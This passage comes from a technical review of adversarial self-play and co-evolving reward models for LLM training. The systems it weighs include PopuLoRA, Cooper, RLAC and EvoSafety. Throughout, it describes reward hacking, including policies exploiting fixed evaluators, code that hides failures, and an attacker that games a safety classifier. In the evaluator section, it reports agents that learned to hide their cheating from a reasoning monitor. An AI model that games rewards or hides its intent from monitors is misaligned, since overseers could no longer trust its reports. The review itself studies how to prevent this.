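An input counts as useful if it crashes some programs but not others, and unhelpful if it crashes none. The system discards inputs that crash every program, since they may be invalid. Training makes useful inputs more likely and unhelpful ones less likely. To enter the coder's training data, a program must pass at least 80% of the tests supplied with the problem and run without crashing on at least 30% of the model's own inputs. The system then keeps at most two of the 16 programs.

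After five rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 41.7% to 46.7% on CodeContests and from 32.4% to 37.5% on LiveCodeBench. In an ablation, replacing the trained tester with randomly varied tests lowered the CodeContests score from 34.8% to 30.7%, which suggests that training the tester to find failures helps. The paper doesn't explain why the full system scored 34.8% in the ablation and 46.7% in the main results.

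ACE gives each role its own adapter on a shared base model, which the researchers chose to keep the roles from interfering with each other. This makes ACE closer to PopuLoRA's single pair than to Absolute Zero, so it is not a counterexample to the case for separate opponents. It also does not test the condition that matters for collusion, because the tester never sees the programs. The researchers warn of another exploit, in which the coder wraps its programs in error handling that hides failures. The supplied tests limit this, since a program that hides an error still has to give the right output.

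### When shared weights work

Shared weights don't rule out progress. Self-play SWE-RL, SPIRAL and CURE each improved a single model that played both roles. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, a shared 3-billion-parameter model scored 94.8% and 60.0% on two tests after self-play, compared with 82.6% and 55.3% when the reward depended only on the format of its answers. Self-RedTeam's shared model also produced more varied attacks than an attacker trained alone, but in that comparison Liu and colleagues varied only whether the defender learned, not whether the weights were shared.

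Absolute Zero doesn't always drift towards easy problems as PopuLoRA's single model did. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that Absolute Zero's proposer wrote varied and increasingly difficult questions, although entropy still collapsed. Absolute Zero originally trained all of the model's weights, whereas PopuLoRA trained only an adapter for its single model. The drift may therefore depend on the training method as well as on sharing a model.

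None of these results shows whether separate weights would have done better. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) compared separate and shared weights more directly, using attackers and defenders. Separate adapters on a frozen base produced safer models than self-play with shared weights at three sizes, from 3 to 14 billion parameters, without loss of reasoning ability. But the shared-weight models were trained by ordinary fine-tuning, so freezing the base may explain some of the difference.

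Separate weights can also help models that aren't competing. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained teams whose members all received the same reward, such as a generator and an evaluator that sends unfinished answers back. Across 36 settings, each trained once, separate adapters learned faster than a shared model and usually reached a higher peak. The researchers traced this to training that gave a 50-token verdict as much weight as a 2,000-token solution, so verdicts had too much influence on the shared model's updates. Reweighting the updates closed the gap, but the shared model then declined after its peak, as the separate adapters had. A proposer and a solver can have the same imbalance if their outputs differ in length.

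Sharing a model can also work well when the roles cooperate. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, trained one model both to search for evidence and to answer from it. The model had a higher average score on seven question-answering benchmarks than earlier single-agent and multi-agent systems. Its rewards also differed from those used in the earlier systems, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

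### Which explanation each comparison supports

The PopuLoRA and Code-A1 comparisons often change several things at once:

| Comparison | Separate weights | Sight of the opponent's work | Total computing | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopuLoRA: one pair instead of one model | Added | Same | More | +3.1 |
| PopuLoRA: four pairs instead of one | Same | Same | More | +0.1 (+10.1 on LiveCodeBench) |
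| Code-A1 instead of shared self-play (1.5B) | Added | Added | More | +1.1 |
| Code-A1 with a blind tester instead of shared self-play (1.5B) | Added | Same | Probably more | −0.9 |
| Code-A1: tester sees the code instead of working blind (1.5B) | Same | Added | About the same | +2.0 |

The evidence is clearest for access to the opponent's work, because the last comparison changes little else, though it covers only one model size. PopuLoRA's result with a single pair could come from either separate weights or more training. Its population also adds opponents, replaces weak adapters and uses more computing, any of which could explain the LiveCodeBench gain. Code-A1 writes 64 sets of tests per problem and shared self-play writes eight, yet Code-A1 still did slightly worse when its tester was blind. This is evidence against separate weights being enough by themselves.

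## Whether a learned evaluator can supply the reward

PopuLoRA, Code-A1 and ACE all run code to decide which side has won, whether or not the opponents share weights. Running code cannot check a biography or a reply to a harmful request, so developers usually score such text with a learned evaluator. The model being trained (the policy) can then earn reward by producing answers that the evaluator overrates.

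Researchers disagree about whether it helps to train the evaluator alongside the policy. Regular updates could correct the evaluator's mistakes as the policy finds them, but they could also train the evaluator to reward outputs that exploit them.

### How an evaluator and a policy drift together

Suppose an evaluator can't judge whether certain answers are right, so it scores them by how confident they sound. The policy writes 100 answers, 50 confident and 50 plain, and half of each kind are right. If developers retrain the evaluator on its own judgements, using the top-scoring half as good examples and the rest as bad ones, they label all the confident answers good and all the plain ones bad. The evaluator's preference for confidence grows, and the policy learns to sound more confident. Once all the answers sound confident, the data contain nothing that could correct the preference.

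Now suppose someone labels the same 100 answers by whether they are right. Confident answers make up 25 of the 50 good examples and 25 of the 50 bad ones. Tone no longer predicts the label, so retraining weakens the preference for confident answers. Retraining can therefore close a gap or widen it, depending on where the labels come from.

Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking includes several results consistent with this. URPO, which trains one model to answer questions and judge answers at the same time, often failed to produce a reliable judge from the model's own scores and still needed human preference data. Wolf and colleagues found that repeatedly updating the reward model reduced exploitation, but only with certain update methods and certain choices of which data to keep.

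Baker and colleagues had a model monitor a coding agent's written reasoning for cheating, which worked better than watching the agent's actions alone. But when they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, agents could learn to hide their intentions from the monitor and keep cheating.

Wang and colleagues conclude that joint training needs either outside preference data or rigorous competition between evaluator and policy. Competition alone is probably not enough. An evaluator trained only to keep the policy's reward low can give every answer the lowest score, much as a proposer can defeat a solver by posing impossible problems. The policy would then learn nothing under GRPO, because every answer would have the same score.

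### Cooper: updating the reward model on checked answers

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model alongside a mathematics solver. Their problems had known answers, so a program could have supplied the reward, but such programs are often too strict. The one they used, Math-Verify, extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the reference answer. In a test, 345 of the 360 responses it accepted were right, but it rejected 204 of the 549 right responses because it often failed to read answers in an unexpected format.

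The reward model, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters and takes the question, the reference answer and the response as input. It judged 89.4% of responses correctly on a benchmark of mathematical answers, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify. Ordinary reward models that weren't given the reference answer scored between 47% and 53%.

For each question, a step of Cooper's training works as follows:

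1. The solver writes 16 responses. The reward model gives each a score between 0 and 1, and GRPO updates the solver.
2. The system picks one response at random from those that Math-Verify accepts. This is the good example.
3. An assistant model, which starts from the same weights as the solver, rewrites the good example so that it reaches a wrong answer. If Math-Verify still accepts the result, the assistant tries again.
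4. The reward model trains on the pair. If the system can't build a valid pair, it skips this update.

The reward model's loss for a pair is:

−log σ(score of good example − score of bad example)

Here the scores are the reward model's raw outputs, and σ converts their difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the good example leads by 2, so training pushes the scores apart.

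Because the bad example in each pair is a rewritten right answer, the two responses should share most of their style, so the reward model has to distinguish them by their mathematics rather than by tone or length. But the solver's own wrong answers aren't used as bad examples, so a trick that appears only in wrong answers would never enter the pairs.

The labels are also less reliable for bad examples than for good ones. Of the 738 responses that Math-Verify rejected in the test, 204 (28%) were correct. The error rate among Cooper's bad examples should be much lower, since the assistant's task is to produce a wrong answer, but a rejection by Math-Verify is weak confirmation that the answer is wrong.

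On the MATH500 benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the fixed reward model fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its training reward rose to nearly 1. The decline presumably continued, since its final score was 29.7%. With joint updates, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. These are the averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Solver | Untrained | Math-Verify as reward | Fixed reward model | Cooper |
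|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.6 | 57.5 | 29.2 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.5 | 42.2 | 24.8 | 42.7 |

(The paper gives 38.91 as Qwen's average with the fixed reward model, but the five scores it lists average 29.2.)

Joint updates prevented the collapse in both models. They also made the reward model better than the program that supervised it, but only by about half a point. Math-Verify alone also prevented the collapse, so most of the benefit in the table comes from not relying on a fixed learned evaluator.

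Hong and colleagues regard reward hacking as a fundamental problem with static reward models. Their experiment can't establish this, because each update to the reward model added both recent answers and labels from an outside check. Updating the reward model on recent answers that it had labelled itself would have shown whether recent answers alone are enough.

The reward model's accuracy also stayed at about 89.7% throughout joint training, close to the 89.4% of the fixed version that the solver learned to exploit. Accuracy on a benchmark of ordinary answers is therefore a poor predictor of exploitation, because a policy needs only a few kinds of answer that the evaluator overrates, and the benchmark may contain none of them.

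### RLAC: a critic that must find a real fault

An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 facts to check, compared with one final answer for a mathematics problem. Checking them all takes a lot of work, and a single score from a reward model is easy to exploit. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead train a critic to decide what to check. The critic identifies a likely mistake in the generator's text, and an external validator determines whether it is real.

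Let R be 1 if the text passes the critic's check and 0 if it fails. A text is entirely correct only if it passes the check it is most likely to fail, which leads to a min-max objective:

max over generators, min over critics: E[R(prompt, text, check)]

The generator earns R and the critic earns 1 − R, so the game is zero-sum. If the critic names something that isn't a fault, the generator gets the point. This prevents the critic from winning by condemning everything, provided the validator is accurate.

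The objective matches the original goal only if the critic finds a fault whenever there is one. Each biography written by the best trained model contained about 27 facts, three of them wrong. Checking four facts at random would miss all three errors about 61% of the time, so the critic has to do much better than chance as errors become rare.

For biographies, the critic picks a sentence and states the suspected error in at most eight words. The validator first checks that the sentence makes that claim, so the critic can't gain by inventing one. It then uses part of FactScore, an automatic fact checker, to compare the claim with Wikipedia. In each round, the generator writes ten biographies of each person, and the critic names four suspected errors in each biography. Both models then train by direct preference optimization, which makes successful outputs more likely relative to unsuccessful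 ones.

With 120 people in the training set, a round takes 4,800 checks, compared with roughly 36,000 to check every fact. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Every fact checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
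| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC's lead over checking everything is small but fairly consistent. With a 4-billion-parameter model and three runs of each method, RLAC's share was 0.831 and the share for checking everything was 0.793, with standard deviations of about 0.02. On medical topics, the shares were 0.955 and 0.945.

The critic became useful only with training. At first it disputed true or trivial claims, and the generator's score dipped from 0.653 to 0.641. In one biography of an Islamic scholar, the untrained critic disputed that she was a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it identified a much more specific error, the claim that a Friday prayer she led had taken place in a mosque.

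FactScore supplied both the training verdicts and the final marks, so these scores would also have risen if the generator had learned to write false claims that FactScore accepts. The comparison with the method that checks every fact is fairer because that method also trained on FactScore's verdicts, but both methods could have gained from the same errors in those verdicts.

The coding experiments avoid this problem. There, the critic writes only a test input, and the validator runs it on the generated program and on a reference program. If the outputs differ, the critic has found a fault. The reference programs came from the original instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which was also one of the two models the researchers trained. They kept only the programs that passed the tests supplied with the data. The benchmarks used separate tests:

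| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, base | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| Fixed reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Supplied tests | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

RLAC trained on 2,000 problems and ran about 192,000 tests, while training on the supplied tests used 22,000 problems and about 7.9 million test runs. RLAC's advantage is under one point for both models. The instruction-tuned model averaged 56.5 when GPT-4o wrote the reference programs instead, so its gains from RLAC didn't depend on using its own programs as references.

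### A frozen critic and a random validator

Wu and colleagues then changed the critic and the validator separately. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Random validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
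| Full system | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

Wu and colleagues call the random version a "noisy" validator, but its verdicts were unrelated to the truth. Its Youden's index was therefore zero, so Rad and colleagues' analysis of reward noise would predict no learning on average. The result confirms that the contest needs a validator with some accuracy, but doesn't show how much.

The frozen critic produced the highest share of correct facts, so by the experiment's main measure, training the critic didn't help. But the generator achieved this partly by writing less, with about five fewer facts per biography than under the full system, and nearly four of those five were correct. Training the critic therefore kept the biographies more informative but added about one wrong fact to each. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a wrong fact does.

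Late in training, the generator passed about 81% of the frozen critic's checks, compared with about 60% of the learning critic's. This suggests the generator had learned which kinds of error the frozen critic tended to detect.

In the coding experiment, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. Exploitation of the frozen critic is a likelier explanation for the fall than programs having fewer errors left, because the model trained with the learning critic wrote slightly better programs. It scored 93.3% on the HumanEval benchmark, compared with 92.1% for the model trained with the frozen critic, although that gap is only two of HumanEval's 164 problems. The frozen critic's tests had also become small variations on earlier ones.

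### Training an evaluator against its exploits

RLAC's evaluator looks for faults in particular answers. Other methods make the reward model the opponent, or train a model to find the reward model's weaknesses before the policy does.

Adversarial preference optimization takes the first approach. Wang and colleagues describe it as an alternating min-max game in which the policy learns to raise its score and the reward model adapts to the policy's current answers. Its main advantage over collecting fresh preferences as the policy changes is that it doesn't need new human labels at every step.

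A reward model trained against the policy still needs examples that the policy didn't write, or it could succeed by giving every answer a low score. Generative adversarial networks solve this problem by including real data. But if the reward model learns only to distinguish the policy's answers from a fixed set of human ones, the policy's best response is to imitate the human answers. An unusual answer that is better than any of them could then score badly. Training the two models against each other would make the reward model harder to fool, but its standard of quality would still be limited by the human answers.

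*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that searches for exploits before training the policy. One model, the Hacker, learns to find answers that a frozen reward model overrates. Another, the Auditor, learns to recognize such answers from the reward model's internal activity. The trained Auditor then gates the reward during the policy's training, so a high score alone isn't enough to earn full credit. In tests on flattery, excessive length and cheating on coding tasks, the method reduced exploitation while maintaining or improving performance on the intended tasks.

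The Auditor has an advantage over a judge that reads only the text, because two answers with the same score may produce different activity inside the reward model. But the Auditor learns from the exploits the Hacker found, and the policy may find others. Training it also requires a reliable way to label the Hacker's answers as exploits, since a high score could mean that the answer is good.

### EvoSafety: an attacker that lost its purpose

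A model can learn to exploit a fixed judge even when it trains against an opponent. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoSafety, which alternates between training an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request, the defender adds a short safety instruction, and a third model replies. A fixed safety classifier gives the attacker a reward of 0 for a safe reply, 0.5 for a controversial one and 1 for an unsafe one.

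With this reward alone, the attacker's score kept rising while its prompts gradually lost the intent of the original requests. In one example, nothing of the request remained. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The attacker had learned to get high scores from the classifier without reliably getting harmful replies from the model under attack. A defender trained only against such prompts would learn about the classifier's mistakes instead of real dangers.

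The researchers therefore changed the attacker's reward to:

- the classifier's score, if the prompt is similar enough to the original request
- 0 otherwise

Earlier methods compared the request with the reply, which requires running the model under attack first. EvoSafety compares the request with the prompt, so it can detect a useless prompt before generating a reply. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the two comparisons are always interchangeable.

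After training with the corrected reward, the attacker succeeded in 92.8% of cases according to the classifier and 86.3% according to GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the reward. The gap between the two judges ranged from about 1 to 35 points for eight existing attack methods, so a gap of 6.5 points isn't evidence of overfitting. The judges' agreement makes it unlikely that the attacker succeeded mostly by fooling the classifier, unless both judges share the same weakness. The main ablations remove other parts of EvoSafety but keep the correction, so they don't measure its contribution.

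If the defender trained only on harmful requests, it could also learn a shortcut, giving the same refusal to every input. EvoSafety therefore also trains it on harmless mathematics questions with known answers. A correct reply receives a reward of at least 0.8, with up to 0.2 more for brevity, and a wrong reply receives zero. Self-RedTeam also rewards its defender for answering harmless prompts, but it uses a classifier to judge whether the defender answered, while EvoSafety can check the reply against the known answer.

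### Whether any evaluator succeeded without an outside check

The outside check took a different form in each system, and the researchers didn't always test what happened without it:

| System | Source of the score | Outside check | Result without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | Reward model, updated | Reference answers and Math-Verify | Not tested with updates |
| RLAC | Critic's choice of fault, updated | Wikipedia or a reference program | No improvement with random verdicts |
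| EvoSafety's attacker | Fixed classifier | Similarity to the original request | Reward rose as prompts lost their intent |
| URPO | The policy itself | Human preference data | Often no reliable evaluator |

EvoSafety's check is the weakest of these because similarity only rules out one way of earning reward without attempting the task, and can't establish that a reply is harmful. The frozen Guide in Self-Guided Self-Play and the quality score in Language Self-Play have the same limitation, since each blocks only the faults its designers anticipated.

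The closest case to an exception is an arithmetic experiment by He and colleagues, in which a model improved while grading its own work. But arithmetic is easy to check, while a biography contains claims that no one can verify by reasoning about the text.

Not every reward needs an outside check, either. RLAC checks only a few of the facts in each biography. CURE used trusted tests to train a tester, then used that tester's own tests to reward a different coder, which made comparable gains. Where checks are expensive, developers could likewise train an evaluator on a limited number of verified cases and rely on it for others. But the new policy may find weaknesses in the evaluator that the verified cases didn't cover, as Cooper's solver did with a reward model trained on 58,700 labelled answers.

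## How far the experiments isolate the effect of adversarial rewards

A clean test of adversarial rewards would train the same two roles on the same kind of task and change only whether the proposer is rewarded when the solver fails. Very few experiments do this. The table compares five of the main studies.

| Study | Models | Length of training | Source of right answers | Opposing reward varied alone? | Collapse measured |
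|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Self-play SWE-RL | Code World Model, 32B | 150 steps | Program tests | Yes | None, only benchmark scores |
| Pu and colleagues, *Survive or Collapse* | Qwen3-4B-Base | Up to 700 steps | Interpreter | No | Accuracy |
| *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Over 230 rounds | Lean compiler | No | Task variety, output variety, plateau |
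| Zhang and colleagues, PasoDoble | Six Qwen base models, 0.5B to 4B | Up to 600 steps | Proposer's own answers | No | Plateau |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues, PopuLoRA | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 200 steps | Python interpreter | No | Task variety, output variety |

None of the five papers gives a number of random seeds (repeated training runs with different random choices) in its main text.

### Changes that come bundled together

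When Wei and colleagues replaced the adversarial difficulty reward with a reward for any valid bug, their model did almost as well. But they don't report a collapse in either version, so the comparison can show whether the adversarial reward improved learning but not whether it prevents collapse. The adversarial reward may also have added little because the validity checks already forced the proposer to break something in the code.

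Code-A1 gave the opposite result. A tester rewarded only for valid tests drifted toward trivial ones, and adding the opposing reward stopped this. Trivial tests are valid, so only the opposing reward discouraged them. The two results are compatible if an opposing reward matters mainly where the validity rules accept easy work, though two systems are too few to establish this.

PasoDoble shows how much the other parts of a system can contribute. For Qwen3-1.7B, Zhang and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time, and the average score of 38.3 fell by:

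- 1.2 points without the source passages
- 2.2 points with a frozen proposer
- 3.2 points with one model in both roles
- 3.6 points without the diversity reward

None of these runs removes the difficulty reward while the proposer keeps training. Which change hurts performance most also depends on model size. Removing the source passages lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 5.1 points, compared with 4.4 for freezing the proposer, but slightly raised the scores of the two smallest models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small models can't understand much of the passages and so write wrong answers to their own questions.

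The other three studies also keep the difficulty reward. Pu and colleagues rewarded the proposer for the solver's failures in every run. PopuLoRA used the same rewards for its single model and its population. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* removed the Guide, but its main ablations don't include a proposer trained on the Guide's score alone. *CompassPlay*, however, replaced the difficulty reward with one that measures usefulness against outside problems, so its comparison both removes the adversarial reward and adds outside information.

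Pu and colleagues' setup could settle much of this with one more variable. Suppose the proposer earned:

validity + λ × (1 − solve rate)

Here validity is 1 for a task that passes the execution check and 0 otherwise. Setting λ to 1 makes the reward adversarial, setting it to 0 removes the opposition, and setting it to −1 rewards the proposer when the solver succeeds. Testing all three values with the data gate on and off, with five runs per combination, would take 30 runs. Pu and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model on one machine with eight GPUs, so a university group could realistically run this experiment. The same design would take far more compute in Self-play SWE-RL, where one standard run uses 512 GPUs.

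### Run length and repeated runs

Some failures appear much sooner than others. Pu and colleagues' ungated solvers reached a false consensus within about 200 steps, and PopuLoRA's single model was writing trivial programs by step 100. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, the proposer without a Guide started to degenerate badly only after about 4 million generated outputs. The researchers say they saw the problem only because they trained for longer than earlier studies had.

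Step counts are a poor way to compare these runs because the steps differ greatly in size. Each step in Pu and colleagues' experiment trains the solver on 8 questions with 16 answers each, so 700 steps use about 90,000 answers. A PopuLoRA solver makes at most 576 attempts per step, so it makes at most about 115,000 in 200 steps. Both totals are below 3% of the 4 million outputs at which the theorem proposer degenerated.

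The shorter runs were not necessarily about to collapse. Each round of theorem proving uses at least 26,584 attempts, so 4 million outputs correspond to at most about 150 rounds, and the runs look similar in length when measured in rounds or steps. How much a model changes also depends on the learning rate and on how many of the outputs carry a training signal. But a run that ends without a collapse is weak evidence of stability unless the researchers also show that a less protected version would have collapsed in the same time. Pu and colleagues show this for their gate, but nobody has shown it for the difficulty reward in the other four systems. Every version of those systems either kept the reward or, in Wei and colleagues' case, did well without it.

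The published margins of error mostly describe something other than variation between training runs:

- Wei and colleagues' 2% is the noise in evaluating a trained model.
- PasoDoble's scores average six answers to each question, which reduces the luck in answering but not the luck in training.
- The 1.1% in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* comes from refitting a curve to parts of one run.
- PopuLoRA's error bars show the spread across adapters that trained against one another in the same run. Some of these are also altered copies or combinations of others, so they are not independent repetitions.

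Results could vary widely between training runs. PopuLoRA's published averages suggest that its single model was trained twice. If so, the two runs differed by about six points in mathematics, which is more than most of the effects in dispute. A few studies, including *CompassPlay* and *Propose, Solve, Verify*, repeated at least some of their training.

### Benchmark gains and stability

A model can score better after a training run that has partly collapsed. PopuLoRA's single model settled on easy problems, and its answers stayed at about 250 tokens while the population's grew to about 1,000, yet its average over ten benchmarks rose by 3.5 points. The model did get better at solving problems, but the benchmark scores don't show that the proposer had stopped producing anything worth learning from, which matters for whether more training would help.

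Training that is going well can also be mistaken for unstable training if its solve rate rises and falls, as it does in PopuLoRA's population.

Reporting the best score can also hide a later decline. For Qwen3-1.7B on the MATH-500 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues report 66.7% in their main results, the best score from PasoDoble's plateau, at step 360. Choosing the best score also makes small differences harder to trust. The version with a frozen proposer, for example, scored 64.0%, well within the plateau's range of 61% to 67%.

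The cumulative solve rate in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* counts every theorem ever proved, so it can level off but never fall. A solver that forgot how to prove some theorems would look the same as one that had stopped improving. The researchers therefore also tracked how many targets the current solver could prove in eight attempts, and this number rose steadily.

### Gains from random rewards

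Three of the five studies used only Qwen models, which is a problem because some Qwen models improve under rewards that contain no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained models from the Qwen2.5-Math family with rewards that were random, depended only on the answer's format, or favoured wrong answers, and scores on standard mathematics benchmarks still rose.

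*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the true answers. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Llama and OLMo2 models trained in the same way improved little or got worse.

Rad and colleagues' analysis of noisy checkers predicts no such gains, and researchers have proposed several explanations for them.

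Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a standard part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit cuts off more of the upward pushes on unlikely tokens. The model therefore does more of what it already tended to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, this included reasoning in the style of computer code, which apparently helps it with mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a related account, in which clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy.

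Another possibility is that the benchmark problems were already in the model's training data (contamination). When researchers showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that its own training problems do not overlap with Qwen's listed sources, but Qwen could still have memorized the test problems.

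*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that random or wrong rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning, which would be consistent with contamination. If the hypothesis is right, the higher score would not mean that the model had become better at mathematics.

But memorized benchmarks probably can't explain everything, since other models have shown similar gains. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens instead of a problem. Accuracy on separate test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% within 500 steps. The outcome was very different when they removed the instruction and left only the random tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The model can't have learned new mathematics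 from random tokens, so training must have brought out an ability it already had but seldom used.

This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that OLMo2 and Llama gained little. *Checking the Checkers* notes that the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models, and leaves the question open.

### What random rewards imply for co-evolving training

A rise in a Qwen model's benchmark score does not by itself show that the proposer wrote useful tasks or that the solver learned anything from the reward. A run with random rewards is a better baseline than the untrained model. Of the five studies, only PasoDoble reports such a run.

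That run, in which a coin flip decided the reward for any correctly formatted answer, produced more than half of the full system's gain over the fine-tuned model. It produced about 81% of the gain on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 50% on the harder MATH-500. Part of this probably came from practice with the required format, since the model's score collapsed when the random reward ignored format. The remaining 6.1 points are better evidence that the solver learned something from the proposer's answers. But they don't show whether the adversarial rewards helped, because a cooperative proposer could also have supplied correct answers.

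Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their proposer was reciting memorized questions. They gave the original Qwen3-1.7B the first 60% of each generated question, and it completed at most 2% of them exactly. For questions generated without source passages, it completed up to 9%. These results suggest that most of the questions were new, but they don't show whether the model had memorized the benchmarks. PasoDoble brought no clear improvement on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions outside the training subject.

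Comparing two trained versions of the same model is more reliable than comparing a trained model with an untrained one, because training can bring out the same existing ability in both versions. But a version that trains on more outputs or loses entropy faster may bring out more of that ability, and PopuLoRA's population differs from its single model in both respects. The population's large lead on LiveCodeBench is less likely to come from memorized answers, because those problems are recent.

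Reward hacking results from small Qwen models may also not generalize to other models. *Checking the Checkers* cites work in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not. The paper points out that a model can't exploit a flaw if it is too weak to produce the behaviour that triggers the flaw. A proposer with 4 billion parameters may therefore avoid reward hacking only because it can't write the disguised random tests that Wei and colleagues worry about.

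The largest experiment in the table, from Meta, used a 32-billion-parameter model, which is small compared with the strongest current systems. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, is less informative on this point because it used a fixed Gemini model to propose problems, as *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* notes.
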